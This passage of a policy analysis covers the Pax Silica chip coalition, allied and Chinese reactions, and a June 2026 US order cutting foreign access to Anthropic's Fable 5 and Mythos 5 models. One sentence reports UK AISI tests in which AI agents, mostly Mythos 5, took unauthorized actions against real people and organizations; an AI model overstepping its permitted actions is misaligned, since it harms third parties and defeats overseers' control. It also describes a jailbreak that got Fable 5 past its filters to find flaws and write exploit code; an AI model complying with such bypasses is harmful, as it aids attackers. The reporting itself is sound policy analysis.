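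A reasonable argument for the deals is that if the United States had refused, the Gulf states might have bought from Huawei when it had enough chips to sell, and American officials would have had no say over how anyone used them. But the episode shows how quickly a country's standing can change. In January 2025 the UAE was in the same group as Portugal, a NATO ally since 1949. Four months later it had an agreement that most treaty allies didn't have or need. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration only in January 2026, after receiving its licence, so membership was not a condition for the licence. In June 2026 Helberg praised the UAE's "courage" and said the two governments were working closely on AI, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

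Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design technology controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Why the EU signed one declaration and not the other

Europeans have the same worry. The January 2025 rule would have given Germany nearly unrestricted access to chips but limited Poland to a quota, although both countries are in the EU's single market. When the EU was deciding whether to join Pax Silica, MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* described a choice between access to AI chips and strategic autonomy, with more American export controls possibly coming. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) calls Washington's use of chip controls "somewhat erratic".

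France was the most hostile. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe. But the European Commission signed the first declaration for the EU on June 25, 2026. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it argued that cooperation would make chip supplies more resilient and even help Europe's technological sovereignty. The timing was awkward for this argument because Washington had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models less than two weeks earlier.

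The San Francisco text reopened the dispute. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists three complaints from EU governments: vague definitions, the term "superintelligence", and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate. The term mattered legally because the EU's AI Act attaches duties to "artificial intelligence", and officials didn't want a second term with an uncertain meaning. The final text has a footnote explaining that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

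The complaint about definitions is harder to fix. If "sensitive technology" can mean almost anything, Washington could cite the declaration when asking an ally to block almost any sale. The ally could still refuse, but it would have to explain why it was not honouring a text it had signed.

EU governments authorized the Commission to negotiate on November 11, but it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony four days later, according to 凤凰网. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days. There appears to be no public record of any of them signing by early December. The delay may be mostly procedural, but it matters because ASML is based in the Netherlands, and a pact to protect chipmaking technology is much weaker without that country.

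### China's charge and the protests in the Philippines

China's government says the coalition divides the world. On November 16 a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". In June, Ding Chun of Fudan University warned that Europe could face American legal constraints beyond US borders and pressure to buy American products (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

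The charge of exclusion is largely true. A coalition of trusted suppliers has to treat some suppliers as untrusted, and everyone involved understands that this means China, although the San Francisco text doesn't name it. "Blockade" is an exaggeration, since neither declaration forbids any trade, and members such as Chile and Australia sell China large amounts of minerals. China's own licence requirements for rare earths also did more than American speeches to convince carmakers and governments that they needed other suppliers. Ding's point about legal constraints is the most serious of the Chinese arguments, and some Europeans would agree with it.

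People in the Philippines object to the coalition's plans there, which include AI data centers and an industrial hub of roughly 16 square kilometres. Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated around the time of the San Francisco meeting, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

Supporters see an opening for the Philippines, which mines a lot of nickel and already packages and tests chips but earns little from the more valuable stages of production. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* adds that the initiative could alter the region's security arrangements. That prospect may attract the government, which is in a dispute with China over the South China Sea, but it also gives residents a reason to fear that a hub would become a target.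 ASPI Strategist lists "social licence", the consent of people who live nearby, among the requirements for mineral production. The coalition seems to have paid less attention to this than to the other requirements, and an agreement signed in Washington doesn't settle who gives up land, water and electricity for a project.

### Who can enforce anything

According to Tao, the European Commission has confirmed that the first declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding. The signatories of the second have not announced any inspectors, penalties or deadlines. If a member let a company sell sensitive equipment to a Chinese chip factory, the others could complain or leave that member out of future projects.

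The United States has stronger tools of its own in its *foreign direct product rules*, which let it require a licence for some goods made entirely abroad if the maker used American technology or software, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Washington can therefore sometimes block a sale from South Korea or the Netherlands without either government's agreement. The rules predate Pax Silica and do not depend on it. Allies may hope that members will be consulted before the United States uses the rules, but no such promise appears in the published accounts of the declarations.

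The system also depends on the United States accepting the limits it asks of its allies. On December 8, 2025, four days before the first signing ceremony, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it scores about 15,800 on the American scale, more than three times the level at which the UAE needed a licence. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. However, Dutch or Japanese ministers whose companies had given up Chinese customers at Washington's request could reasonably object to Nvidia keeping its own.

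## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

Until 2026, American export controls on AI mostly covered chips and the machines that make them. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied them to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off foreigners everywhere, treating Britons and Canadians the same as citizens of China or Russia. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

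### From the launch to the return of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, as reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

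Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, 10:21 p.m. in London. The company shut down both models within hours, but its older models kept working.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Launch | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce Department order | Nobody | Nobody |
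| June 26 | Second letter from the department | Nobody | More than 100 US organizations |
| June 30 | End of the export controls | The public, from July 1 | US organizations, with international partners still waiting |

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 included major companies and government agencies. The second letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, which stayed offline for almost three weeks.

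Foreign access to Mythos 5 took longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the export controls had ended, but that the company was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to more partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept a say over who could use Mythos 5 after lifting the order.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a signed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

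A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power, prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, which programmers ask AI models to do every day.

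Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models and described what they did. The government has published nothing comparable to support its account.

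In July, House members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer was awkward because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

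Some people suspected a political motive for the ban. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, which Sobhan (2026) describes as vetted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government also let Anthropic's models return fairly quickly. Security concerns and the bad relationship probably both played a part, since the administration gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties but only made a request of OpenAI.

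### Is using a chatbot an export?

The department used an *is-informed letter*, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. The US government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second is a regulation that requires a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. This regulation fits the order badly, because the order covered foreigners from every country, whatever they were doing. US permanent residents don't count as foreign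 under these rules.

Using the models from abroad may not count as an export at all. A programmer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer from a computer running the model, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. That advice was still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

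The rules also cover technology shared with foreigners inside the United States, so showing it to a French engineer in California counts as exporting it to France. But sharing counts as an export only if there is a *release* of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's answer doesn't fit that term well. In 2016 the bureau explained that a brief look at an item or potential access to technology is not necessarily a release.

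The department could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model through *distillation*, in which they send it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

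Rozenshtein suggests another argument the department could make. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer might be controlled technology. But that would support a ban on certain answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The legal case is strongest for the weights, which almost no customers see, but the order mostly stopped ordinary use, where the case is weakest.

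No court had ruled on any of this by the time the controls ended. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, which may have made the case moot. The department did not concede the legal point, so it could send a similar letter to another developer.

### No exemption for allies

The ban did not exempt any allied government or its citizens, and there is no public sign that Washington consulted an ally first. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this letter had not gone through such a review. The State Department would normally warn foreign governments, but because the procedure didn't require its approval, there was no obvious point at which to do so.

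Even if the order had exempted users from allies such as Britain and Japan, Anthropic would still have had to check the nationality of a very large number of people, and would probably have switched Fable 5 off at first.

Mythos 5 was different because only selected organizations had it, and Anthropic knew who they were. The second letter could have included a few British hospitals or Canadian banks alongside the American organizations. Instead, a Canadian who worked for an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 after June 26, while a Canadian power company had to wait, even though the two companies may run the same software with the same flaws.

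At least one part of an allied government gained or regained access to Mythos 5 within weeks of the order. UK AISI was testing it and other models in July when its agents acted against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Much less is public about when foreign companies got access.

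### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on the security of advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the ban. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Officials run classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
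2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the review of up to 30 days comes before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. If a developer then gave its partners the model two weeks before the public, the government could have it up to 44 days before public release.

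The order doesn't mention allies. A foreign government could in principle be a trusted partner, but it would get the model only after American officials did. In September, the White House requested the same sequence for UK AISI.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the ban a stark contradiction of that promise. The ban did contradict it politically, but the clause legally limits only the section it appears in, and Lutnick used export control powers that Congress had granted years earlier.

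The think tank's larger claim is that the process is voluntary in name only, and good evidence supports it. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also criticised the arrangement, calling it a "de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

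Officials say the process is flexible and avoids heavy regulation. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review could help because officials may find dangerous capabilities before the public gets a model. It also warns that a voluntary process will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

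### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details. On August 4, White House staff went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration had decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from leaks and people who were briefed.

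| Question | What has come out |
| --- | --- |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Does it cover models with public weights? | Apparently not |
| Which version do developers submit? | One as close to launch as possible |
| How long is the review? | Up to 30 days |
| Who does it? | Officials from several parts of the administration |
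| Who counts as a trusted partner? | Unknown |
| Can a foreign government be one? | Unknown |

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that during the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments that log who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would address a gap, because a company can otherwise use a powerful model internally long before anyone outside has examined it.

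The apparent omission of public-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds, because no government can recall one after its release. The strongest of them are Chinese and would not have gone through a voluntary American review anyway. Still, leaving out public-weight models means the US government reviews only the models it can switch off.

There are decent reasons for keeping parts of the framework secret. A hostile developer could use a published threshold for cyber capability to work out what American officials can measure, and spies would be interested in a list of partners with early access. Neither reason applies to the basic rules, such as how long a review lasts or whether an allied government may take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only the companies know what is in it.

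### May developers show models to foreign governments?

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared on Lawfare. One of the main uncertainties it listed was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the practical answer for Britain had changed twice, when the White House made its request in September and when it reversed that request in October. Besides the security argument, Stan quotes a simpler reason for the United States to go first, "Because they're American companies". The Straits Times described the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. But the reversal became public through a newspaper report, and it covered one institute in one country. If it changed the framework, nobody outside the process can read the change.

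Other governments' positions are even less clear. Japan, Canada and Australia have testing institutes but no publicly reported permission like Britain's. The EU could one day use its AI Act to demand access to a model while the White House was asking the developer to wait. To avoid that conflict, American developers would presumably delay the European launch, which would leave European customers worse off.

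### Evian and the allied responses

The ban came just before the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Evian, France. On June 17, five days after the order, President Trump and other leaders met there with heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Participants at the summit also discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" use restricted American models.

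The term "trusted partners" already had other uses. In the executive order, it refers to organizations that get early access to a model, and in the Commerce Department's letter of June 26 it referred to the American organizations allowed to use Mythos 5. A scheme for governments would need its own rules on which countries qualify, what they must do to protect a model and whether they keep access in an emergency. No such rules appear to have come out of Evian. In August, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond.

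Allies have meanwhile looked for other options. Canada proposed a plan for like-minded countries, and the EU worked to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership in October, and the Paris Call, an international appeal, followed in November. These efforts may reduce dependence on the United States over several years, but they can't restore an American model that the Commerce Department has ordered offline.

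The quickest substitute for a foreign company may be a Chinese model with public weights, though Washington would dislike that choice. The company could run the model on its own computers, so nobody could withdraw it. According to Anthropic, one such model, Kimi K2.7, could do everything in the Amazon report that had alarmed the government. The company would still give up some capability and take on other risks, such as backdoors.

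### Speed against predictability

The case for acting fast is that harm from a cyber-capable model can't be undone. If hackers use it to find flaws in a hospital's software, they will still know about those flaws even if the model is switched off the next day. A public warning would also have been risky, because attackers who knew access would end on Monday could have spent the weekend using the model as much as possible. The government says it first asked Anthropic to act and the company refused.

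The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It might have done some of this without the order, but probably not within 18 days.

These arguments support a short emergency stop, but they are weaker support for what the government did. A ban by nationality does nothing to stop American criminals, and this one took the models away from American defenders for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. If the other models could do the same things, stopping Fable 5 gave little protection while those models stayed online.

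The main consequence for foreign customers was learning that access could end without notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every product and internal tool that calls a restricted model, including those that switch to the newest model automatically. It also advised them to know the nationalities of the people who use the model and to choose a replacement in advance.

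If a Dutch software company had built Fable 5 into a tool that checks its customers' code, the tool would have stopped working or fallen back to an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, on the night of June 12. The company would then have spent a few days testing whether the older model caught the same mistakes and checking whether its own contracts allowed the change. A foreign security team that relied on Mythos 5 would have had a bigger problem because, according to Anthropic, no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

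The government could have warned its allies without delaying the ban. It could have called London, Ottawa or Tokyo an hour before sending the letter, and these governments already keep far more sensitive American secrets. Britain's testers had worked on Fable's safeguards, so they could have given a second opinion on the Amazon report. The San Francisco Declaration of November still appears to contain no promise of such a call next time.

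Clearer rules would help companies as well as governments. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so developers could see in advance which models might need a licence. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The government might dispute that score, but foreign customers would at least know what the two sides disagreed about.
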